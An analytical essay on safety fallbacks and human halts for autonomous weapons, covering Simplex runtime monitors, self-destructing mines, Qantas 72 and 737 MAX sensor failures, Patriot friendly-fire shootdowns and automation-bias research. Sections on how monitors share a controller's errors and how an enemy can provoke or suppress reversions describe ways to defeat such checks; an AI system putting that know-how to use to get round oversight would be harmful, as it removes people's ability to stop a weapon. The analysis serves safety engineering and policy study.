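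A better fallback might therefore be a simpler firing rule, such as firing only at contacts that are flying faster than 250 m/s, less than 50 metres above the sea and almost straight at the ship. A monitor can measure all three, and airliners don't normally fly like that. However, a friendly fighter might, and an enemy could evade the rule by sending slower or higher missiles.

The Department of Defense exempts some defensive systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. A system is exempt if it defends crewed ships or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks, an operator supervises it, and it targets materiel, such as missiles, rather than people.

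### A gun behind a fence

In engineering terms, a sentry gun is the easiest of the four to stop safely. It needs no fuel to stay in place and can keep its barrel locked indefinitely. The soldiers behind it lose some protection, but they may have time to deal with the problem. Someone running at 5 m/s needs 100 seconds to cross 500 metres of open ground, and a truck at 15 m/s needs about 33. But if a printed pattern or a flash of light reliably halts the gun, attackers will use one to stop it when it suits them.

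The 1996 protocol suggests a way to make the gun's task more measurable. It allows anti-personnel mines without the required self-destruction and self-deactivation features only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor and that a fence or similar barrier protects to keep civilians out. Mines that throw fragments across an arc of less than 90 degrees can go without the marking and barrier for up to 72 hours if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area. Sentry guns aren't mines under the protocol, but under a similar rule, checking whether a person is inside the fence could partly replace judging whether that person is a civilian.

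A monitor can settle the second question if soldiers keep the fence intact and keep civilians out. The rule would still not protect a child who crawls under the fence or a wounded soldier already inside it.

### Mines that switch themselves off

Some mines have an automatic safe mode with an international reliability standard. A self-destructing mine explodes after a set time. Self-deactivation is a backup in which a part the mine needs, such as a battery, runs out permanently and leaves the mine unable to work.

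For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, the protocol allows no more than 10 per cent to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand to still function as a mine after 120 days. A mine with a 10 per cent self-destruct failure rate meets the second limit if its backup mechanism fails no more than 1 per cent of the time and the two mechanisms fail independently, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. But damage on landing could affect both mechanisms, so engineers can't assume independence.

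The numbers matter more as armies automate mine-laying. Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*, reports tests of an autonomous version of the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. If a field of 960 mines only just met the standard, 96 would not have self-destructed after 30 days, and on average about one would still work after 120 days. But the percentages apply only to anti-personnel mines. For other scatterable mines, such as anti-tank mines, an effective self-destruction or neutralization mechanism and a backup are required only "to the extent feasible".

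In a 2002 report, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compared the Pentagon's claims about self-destructing mines with evidence from the 1991 Gulf War. The responsible Pentagon office claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99 per cent of the time and self-deactivation more than 99.999 per cent. It had tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years and none were left live, so the true rate of live mines under those conditions is probably below one in 22,000. But according to the Army's 1998 field manual, 2 to 5 per cent of mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That contradicts the 99.99 per cent claim but is compatible with the test result, because the batteries in mines that failed to self-destruct would later have run out, deactivating the mines.

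US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 should have remained, but a contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977 there.

The Department of Defense called the contractor's data questionable because the contractor had reported 746 dud RAAM anti-tank mines, although US forces had fired only 432. This is a serious objection, since it suggests that the contractor misidentified ordnance. But removing every RAAM from the count still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the number predicted for the whole war. GAO also notes that the department offered no alternative data, and that the department's own programme manager had visited the site and found the contractor's techniques and records thorough and accurate.

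Many of those duds may have been unable to work as mines, but some may still have been dangerous. Members of the contractor's staff believed they had seen duds of another type, Gator, explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, and they suspected the heat had set them off. A mine can therefore meet the requirement that it no longer function as a mine and still be unsafe to walk past.

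Later tests also found problems. A 2000 Army study gave dud rates of over 7 per cent for RAAM mines with short timers and over 10 per cent for those with long ones. In a test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, although GAO lists only one of them as a dud that could have exploded. Army manuals warn that self-destructing mines are less reliable on snow, hillsides and sand, which is common in Kuwait. Elapsed time is one of the easiest properties for a weapon to measure, but the proving-ground figures were still a poor guide to what happened after the war.

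Some officers refused to rely on the timers. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many had privately said they would never use scatterable mines where their own soldiers were operating. But the mines are still current weapons. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* reports evidence that US forces may have used Gator mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026.

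Even a perfect timer only limits how long a mine is dangerous. Until the timer runs out, a mine that explodes when someone steps near it will kill a farmer as readily as a soldier. The people who place it have to judge in advance whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

### Is it enough to be safer than continuing?

Supporters of automatic fallbacks can reply that a safe mode doesn't have to be perfectly safe. If the targeting software malfunctions, a drone that disarms itself and crashes in a field is probably better than one that continues the attack. The Pentagon also accepts some risk. Its directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, which "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

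This reply is convincing for the drone and often for the sentry gun. For the ship, someone has to show that stopping really is safer. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is an airliner, *H* the expected deaths from firing at an airliner, and *C* the expected deaths from holding fire against a missile. Holding fire is better if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the airliner carries 200 people, all of whom would die, and the missile would kill 30 sailors, the ship should hold fire when *p* is above 30/230, or about 13 per cent. If the missile would kill 100 sailors, the threshold rises to 33 per cent.

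The ship's sensors can't measure these quantities directly. To estimate *p*, engineers need to know how often the software is wrong in the circumstances that set off the monitor, and anomalies may be too rare to provide much data. The formula also gives a sailor's life the same weight as a passenger's, which is a moral choice. Commanders can make that choice before the ship sails, and with only 28 seconds available during an encounter, they may have to. They would then be deciding for all future contacts of a certain kind without knowing anything about any particular one.

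A Simplex proof wouldn't settle the comparison, because it doesn't show how many people are likely to die on either course. Engineers would also need statistics, preferably from conditions more like those in Kuwait than those on a proving ground.

A fallback and a human halt both stop the weapon, so comparing the fallback with continuing to operate is also the wrong way to choose between them. They differ in what happens once the fault clears. An automatic switch back to normal operation would let a sentry gun fire at whoever was in front of it, whereas after a human halt someone would have to look first.

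## How do automatic fallbacks fail?

The safety proof for the Simplex architecture holds only while its premises are true. Airliners have carried automatic protections for decades, so accident investigators know a good deal about how such premises fail. Two well-documented cases began with bad sensor data.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

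The flight computers had ordered the dive to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Three units on the A330 reported this angle, and one had begun to send brief wrong values, or spikes, marked as valid. The computers followed three rules meant to keep one bad unit from affecting the flight.

1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
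2. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either jumped away from the middle value, they kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, they took a new average without first comparing the three values.

A single short spike did no harm under these rules, but the computers accepted a second spike as real if it was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus's simulations reproduced the dive with unit 1 reading 50.6 degrees and unit 2 reading 2.3, which average about 26. The stall protection then ordered 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters pitching up at high speed added another 6. The pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds, and again for about 2.8 seconds in a second, milder dive less than three minutes later.

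The stall protection resembles a Simplex fallback because it overrides the pilot near a limit, but it ran on the same computers that normally flew the aircraft, whereas Simplex hands control to a separate, simpler controller. Like Simplex, the A330 could also revert to a simpler control mode, which lacked the stall protection, and this may have helped. Each computer had a command channel and a monitor channel that checked its results. The spikes made the two channels disagree, and the system eventually reverted to the simpler mode. According to the simulations, this limited the second dive to 6 degrees of elevator. A true Simplex monitor would still have failed if it had relied on the same average, because the proof assumes a correct estimate of the state.

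Different teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against one team's coding mistakes, but the gap was in the specification both teams used. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations during development had all missed it.

Airbus redesigned the calculation to prevent the same failure. The redesign doesn't help with patterns nobody has thought of, and the ATSB notes that engineers can guarantee that every requirement is correct only in the simplest systems. The ATSB knew of only one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. A thousand drones would have to fly day and night for over three years to match that total, so a military could field a drone with a similar flaw and not find it for years.

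### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Java in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. AIN (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators named nine main contributing factors, including a faulty reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. The reading triggered MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a faulty reading from one sensor, killing all 157 people on board.

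A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019). A warning light should have alerted the pilots that the plane's sensors disagreed. According to Anchorage Daily News (2019), a software bug disabled the light unless the airline had bought an optional feature, which Lion Air had not.

MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the false reading lasted. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had not looked at repeated erroneous activations. The company had also followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

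MCAS was even less like Simplex than the A330's protections were. It had no independent monitor, and its only fallback was the pilots. Simplex engineers prove that the fallback can recover, but Boeing relied on an assumption about how fast people react. The Simplex proof also covers any number of interventions, while an analysis of one MCAS activation couldn't show that a crew would cope with repeated activations.

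Pilots could stop MCAS with cutout switches, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight did. But the pilot's report didn't mention the nose-down movements or the use of the switches, so the maintenance engineer didn't realize how serious the fault was. The next morning a different crew took off with the same fault. Stopping a malfunctioning machine may therefore only postpone an accident if the people who restart it don't learn why it was stopped.

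Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to an erroneous reading, and never commands more than the pilots can override with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. When they disagree, MCAS stays off and the pilots fly without it. An autonomous weapon has no pilot to take over, so its designers would probably treat disagreement as a reason to stop. One bad sensor could then halt a weapon that was otherwise working properly.

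### A wrong model, a late switch or a faulty fallback

Even with correct sensor readings, a fallback can still fail if the monitor miscalculates what the machine will do next. The drone in the earlier example, flying at 20 m/s, reverts 54 metres from its boundary because its model assumes it can brake at 4 m/s². If a heavy load or a weak battery reduces that to 3 m/s², the drone needs about 67 metres to stop and crosses the boundary by about 13. Engineers can assume the weaker braking from the start and set the drone to revert at about 71 metres, but each such allowance gives the untrusted controller less room, as in the model-car experiments.

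The monitor may also finish its calculation too late. Black-Box Simplex then uses its stored plan, but Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues caution in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that the method doesn't suit a system whose checks often time out, because the system's performance will suffer. The commands in a stored plan also don't react to wind or sensor error, so a longer plan is harder to approve.

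A faulty fallback is easier to handle, provided the monitor checks its plans. In a simulation of seven robots, the fallback proposed commands that would have made two robots' paths cross. The monitor rejected them and used the previous plan, and the robots stayed apart. But this check can only detect a bad plan. If the mechanism that disarms a drone's warhead has jammed, the monitor may approve a plan to disarm and land, and the drone will land with a live warhead.

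### When the monitor shares the controller's mistake

Suppose a drone's vision model overlooks a bus next to the target. If the monitor gets its list of nearby vehicles from the same model, the bus is missing from that list too. The attack then meets every rule the monitor can check, so the monitor doesn't switch to the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the general problem of formally correct reasoning about an incorrect model of the world.

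Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars, gives the monitor its own way of detecting obstacles. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that engineers can analyse. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If *k* were 0.02 and *b* were 0.3 metres, for example, the guarantee would cover anything at least 1.3 metres tall at 50 metres. This in turn determines how fast the car can go and still be sure of stopping. If the learned software misses a critical obstacle, the safety layer, which contains the monitor and the fallback, brakes to a halt.

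The drawback is that the safety layer can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops for harmless ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets it use lane positions from the learned software. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest. It also alerts the learned planner to an obstacle the planner missed, and takes over only if the new plan is still unsafe.

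Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified outputs, so Bansal and colleagues worked out when it does no harm. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to a bad driving command directly, *f*₂ the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If only obstacle detection fails, the learned software alone gives a bad command with probability *f*₂, and both Simplex designs reduce this to zero. If both kinds of detection fail, the probabilities are:

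- learned software alone: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂
- Perception Simplex: *f*₁
- Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

If every *f* is one half, these come to 75, 50 and 62.5 per cent. Synergistic Simplex thus provides less protection against a double failure but causes fewer unnecessary stops.

The safety layer must not use any input that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, such as the output of an image-cleaning step. Bansal and colleagues prove that a fault in a shared input could mislead the detector and the safety layer together, a possibility that Perception Simplex had ruled out. They exclude such inputs from the design.

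Researchers tested the designs in a driving simulator, running each system 10 times in each experiment. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road.

| Result | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

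Neither Simplex design finished the route with an obstacle in the lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a different simulator, where the planner could respond to the safety layer's information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested two-way communication between the planner and the safety layer in one system.

The results are promising for parked obstacles on an empty road, but the guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary, sensors work and lane detection is correct. The last assumption may be the weakest. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither depends on the other's output, but lane and obstacle detection here use the same camera and lidar data. Heavy rain could degrade both at once, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

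The lidar check also detects obstacles without identifying them. On a weapon, an equivalent check might detect a bus-sized object beside the target, but not who was inside. Engineers could add a second learned model to identify the occupants, but if they trained it on similar images, it might make the same mistake as the first.

### Why most reversions may be false alarms

Even a monitor with good, independent sensors will sometimes revert to the fallback when there is no hazard. If hazards are rare, these unwarranted reversions can far outnumber the warranted ones. Suppose a monitor makes a million decisions, 100 of which involve a real hazard. It detects 99 per cent of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the 999,900 safe cases. That gives 99 warranted reversions and 9,999 unwarranted ones, so only about 1 per cent of the reversions are warranted.

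If the monitor decides every tenth of a second, a million decisions take about 28 hours, and it reverts to the fallback roughly every ten seconds. A drone on a ten-minute flight would go through 6,000 checks. To complete nine out of ten flights without a false alarm, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 57,000 checks, assuming errors at different checks are independent.

This affects some monitors much more than others. A monitor that compares a position with a boundary only does simple arithmetic, and good navigation equipment makes few random errors. Checking whether a vision model has misread a scene requires statistical judgment, and that check may be the more important one for a weapon.

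Whether 101 unwarranted reversions for each warranted one are too many depends on their consequences. F-16 pilots accept nuisance activations that last a few seconds, but soldiers waiting for a drone to stop an approaching tank would probably not accept a hundred abandoned attacks for each mistake prevented.

The usual remedy is a second detector. The table applies the same error rates to two detectors whose mistakes are independent.

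| Rule for reverting | Hazards detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of reversions warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Both detectors must agree | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Either detector is enough | 99.99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring two detectors to agree removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and misses only one more hazard. The real gain would be smaller, because two cameras in the same fog tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers could instead require one detector to raise the alarm at two checks in a row. The drone near its boundary would then have to start about 4 metres further out to allow for the extra tenth of a second. But many errors last longer than a tenth of a second, and the A330's timing rules show that a filter for brief faults can still let some through.

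A monitor's error rates can also depend on where engineers measure them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that an alarm threshold estimated from tests is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. A monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on a test range could do much worse in a smoky town.

### When many machines revert together

A fallback that works for one machine can keep a group from finishing its task. In the original Black-Box Simplex, the monitor checks one joint plan for the group, and if it rejects that plan, every robot switches to the fallback. Sheikhi and colleagues tested this on robots crossing a circle to targets on the far side. The fallback steered them out of the circle to avoid collisions. Once they had spread out, the monitor returned control to the main controller, the robots headed for the crowded middle, and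 the monitor switched them to the fallback again. This cycle could repeat until the simulation ended.

The researchers also tried command blending, in which the monitor replaces new commands with stored ones one robot at a time, rechecking the joint plan after each change until it is safe. In the worst case, all the robots revert, as before. The table gives the average share of robots that reached their targets or came close, over 20 runs.

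| Robots | All revert together | Command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The 8 per cent average for 12 robots suggests that the earlier simulation, in which all 12 arrived, was unusually lucky, although the settings may have differed.

Blending takes more computing time because the monitor may have to check the plan once for every robot. It also does not suit tasks that need all the machines or none. In these tests, one central monitor had every robot's position and plan, but drones under radio jamming might not be able to share that information. If each drone reverted separately, its path home would be safe only if the others flew as predicted, and a shared fault could send the whole group to the same landing area at once.

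### Reversions that an enemy provokes

False-alarm rates describe chance errors, but an enemy can cause errors deliberately. An enemy who knows what makes a weapon revert, and can create those conditions or make the sensors report them, can put the weapon out of action without shooting it down. The safety proof may still hold, because it doesn't cover whether the weapon completes its mission.

The rule for returning control affects how much an enemy gains by provoking a reversion. The enemy has to keep up the deception against an unlatched system, but a single brief deception may be enough to end an attack by a latched one. A human halt has this weakness too, particularly if the person takes a long time to answer or can't be reached.

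Engineers can make deception harder by combining sensors that work on different principles and by authenticating the signals a weapon relies on. They can also give the weapon a fallback that preserves part of its function, such as a simpler firing rule for a ship's defences. None of these measures fully solves the problem. If several sensors must agree before the weapon reverts to its fallback, an enemy will find it harder to provoke a false alarm, but can keep a mistaken attack going by deceiving just one sensor. Bansal and colleagues leave adversarial road users as an open problem, even for a car that only has to avoid obstacles.

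Testers can measure how often a monitor switches to the fallback controller when a skilled opponent tries to trigger the switch. This rate is more informative than the monitor's false-alarm rate under ordinary conditions.

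## How well do people halt and re-authorize automated weapons?

A human halt depends on a person much as a reversion depends on a monitor. That person must notice the anomaly, act in time and later judge correctly whether the weapon may resume. Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq tested all three abilities. US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of each other, killing three people. Between the two accidents, commanders introduced something close to a human halt.

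Patriot is an air and missile defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Its radar detects an object and its software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, and it gave operators few points at which to intervene. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and had argued for caution with the automatic mode since 1992.

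### One minute to decide about a Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

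Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado matched them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and the aircrew didn't know about it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The battery's crew also hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

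*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the crew had acted within existing procedures. The British board counted those procedures among the causes of the shootdown, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A halt could therefore have saved the airmen even if nobody had identified the object, and a programmed delay might have done the same. But a real anti-radiation missile would have kept approaching the radar during that time. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, so the crew may have had longer to doubt the symbol than the board's figure suggests.

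### A halt that ended in a launch

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. Hawley reports that the batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, which in effect put a human halt before every engagement.

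On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, but its own seeker found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

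The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's public account, which differs from Hawley's. In it, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report, quotes the investigation's findings that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's version better than it fits a plain order to fire. Hawley had read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but his account is still the main evidence of what the director intended.

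If Hawley's account is right, the halt worked until the director ordered the launchers back to ready. That order also released a shot that the software had already chosen, so the director re-authorized an attack without meaning to. A safer design would cancel any waiting engagement when a launcher returns to ready, or return the launcher in semi-automatic mode, so that preparing to fire and firing require separate decisions. It would also display the current mode where the person giving the order can see it.

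Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight. An Army board thought the operators had enough evidence at the time to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight. White's father said the missiles reached the jet in less than ten seconds. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

The rules then changed again.

| Period | What it took to fire | What happened |
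|---|---|---|
| Up to the Tornado | The crew could fire in self-defence at an apparent anti-radiation missile | Two British airmen died |
| After the Tornado | Someone returned a launcher to ready, and the software fired | A US pilot died |
| After the F/A-18 | The Air Force had to authorize each shot | Patriot did not fire again, and no more ballistic missiles came |

Hawley thinks the last rule took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more came, so the war didn't show how much harm the stricter halt would have done, but it could have been serious. The Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005) counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none caused damage or deaths.

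Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. The software's error rate per observation was far lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if there were only a million observations, two mistaken engagements would be one in 500,000. As with a monitor looking for rare hazards, a very low error rate still produced a large share of false alarms. The Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions, and recommended more operator control.

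Giving operators more control requires operators who can use it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests before the war had revealed classification errors, but operators' training did not include this information. The Army drilled its crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. According to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

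After the accidents, the Army added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But by 2017 courses were not much longer, according to Hawley, and the same kinds of error still appeared in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Other systems have had similar accidents. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook a Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both of the jet's crew ejected safely.

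### Reaching the controls and understanding the situation

Research on automated cars gives a better idea of how quickly people can step in, because experimenters can repeat the same emergency many times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the experiment.

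These times end when the driver brakes, steers or otherwise takes over, which is possible without understanding much of the situation. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Placement stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

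A supervisor watching for trouble could therefore probably press a stop button in about three seconds, by which time the drone in the earlier example would be about 150 metres past its boundary. Deciding whether to restart it would take much longer. Twenty seconds was not quite enough to take in a few cars on a three-lane road, and a weapon's supervisor may be looking at an unfamiliar town through one camera.

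The Patriot accidents fit this distinction. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, far longer than most drivers need to brake, so slow reactions don't explain their mistake. They lacked information and had learned to trust the symbol on their screen. After the second launch, someone would have had ten seconds to abort, which is enough time to press a button but perhaps not to discover that the missile on the screen didn't exist.

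Drivers in these experiments also expect to have to take over, and most get a warning, whereas a Patriot operator may wait for months. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this problem, and thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

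If a monitor has already stopped the weapon, the supervisor does not have to rush to halt it. But the supervisor still has to understand the situation before restarting the weapon, and may have only until the battery runs out.

### Too much trust, or too little

People show automation bias when they rely on software more than its accuracy justifies. They may miss a danger because the software gave no warning, or act on a false warning. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting software that is more reliable than one's own judgement. Either error can lead to a wrong decision about re-authorizing a weapon.

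*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in a national security scenario, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the researchers said the adviser was.

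This suggests a short introduction to a weapon's software could make supervisors worse at judging it, if their suspicion turns into overconfidence. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training, so it can't show that this would happen.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this but acknowledge they can't prove it.

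There are other possible explanations. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more careful than those who didn't. They also took it in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn published their results, so they had had more time to see AI make mistakes. The 12-minute questionnaire also didn't reproduce the experience of being under fire or of working for months with software that is nearly always right.

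That last difference matters because good software can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Human halts create a similar problem. If only one halt in a hundred is warranted, as in the earlier example of a monitor for rare hazards, a supervisor who approves every restart will be right 99 times out of 100 and would learn from experience to approve the hundredth too. Testers could check for this by inserting halts with known faults into exercises and counting how many restarts supervisors wrongly approve.

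Trusting an automated system too little can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis couldn't determine types of aircraft, which makes that claim doubtful. But Aegis did correctly show the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew believed it was descending.

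### Operator load in Ukraine

Ukraine's Avengers platform can produce 12,000 targets a week, a volume that peacetime experiments rarely approach. Spending five minutes validating each target would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. Five people working the same hours would have one minute per target, about as long as the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. Whether people can review targets meaningfully at this volume therefore depends a good deal on how many reviewers an army assigns.

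Ukraine has few drone operators to spare. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorized strength, and some have as little as 30 per cent. Russia's Rubicon drone unit targets drone operators specifically, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its operators in a week. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to remove operators from the battlefield, at first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country. Working remotely would protect operators and might give them quieter conditions for deciding whether to halt a weapon, but they would depend even more on communications that the enemy can jam.

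The evidence on rubber-stamping is weaker. The Cipher Brief says that it has already been observed in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to decide on targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The Cipher Brief does not report how long Ukrainian analysts spend on each target or how often they reject one, which would be better measures of the quality of human control than the number of targets.

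The United States is also asking fewer people to do more. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong, although the software may have removed mostly clerical work.

### Drones without a link

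A supervisor can't re-authorize a weapon that can't receive the decision. Two attacks reported in 2026 may have involved such weapons, though the type of evidence differs between the two.

The earlier attack took place near Bakhmut in about 2024. A swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). The claim that AI identified the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. A manufacturer knows how its product works but also benefits from advertising what it can do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz offers no independent confirmation of how the drones chose their targets.

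The evidence is better for the attack in Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone that apparently had no antenna killed three civilians in July 2026. Ukrainian investigators and other experts examined the wreckage, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. Wreckage is good evidence that a drone had no radio, but this investigation was conducted by one side in the war.

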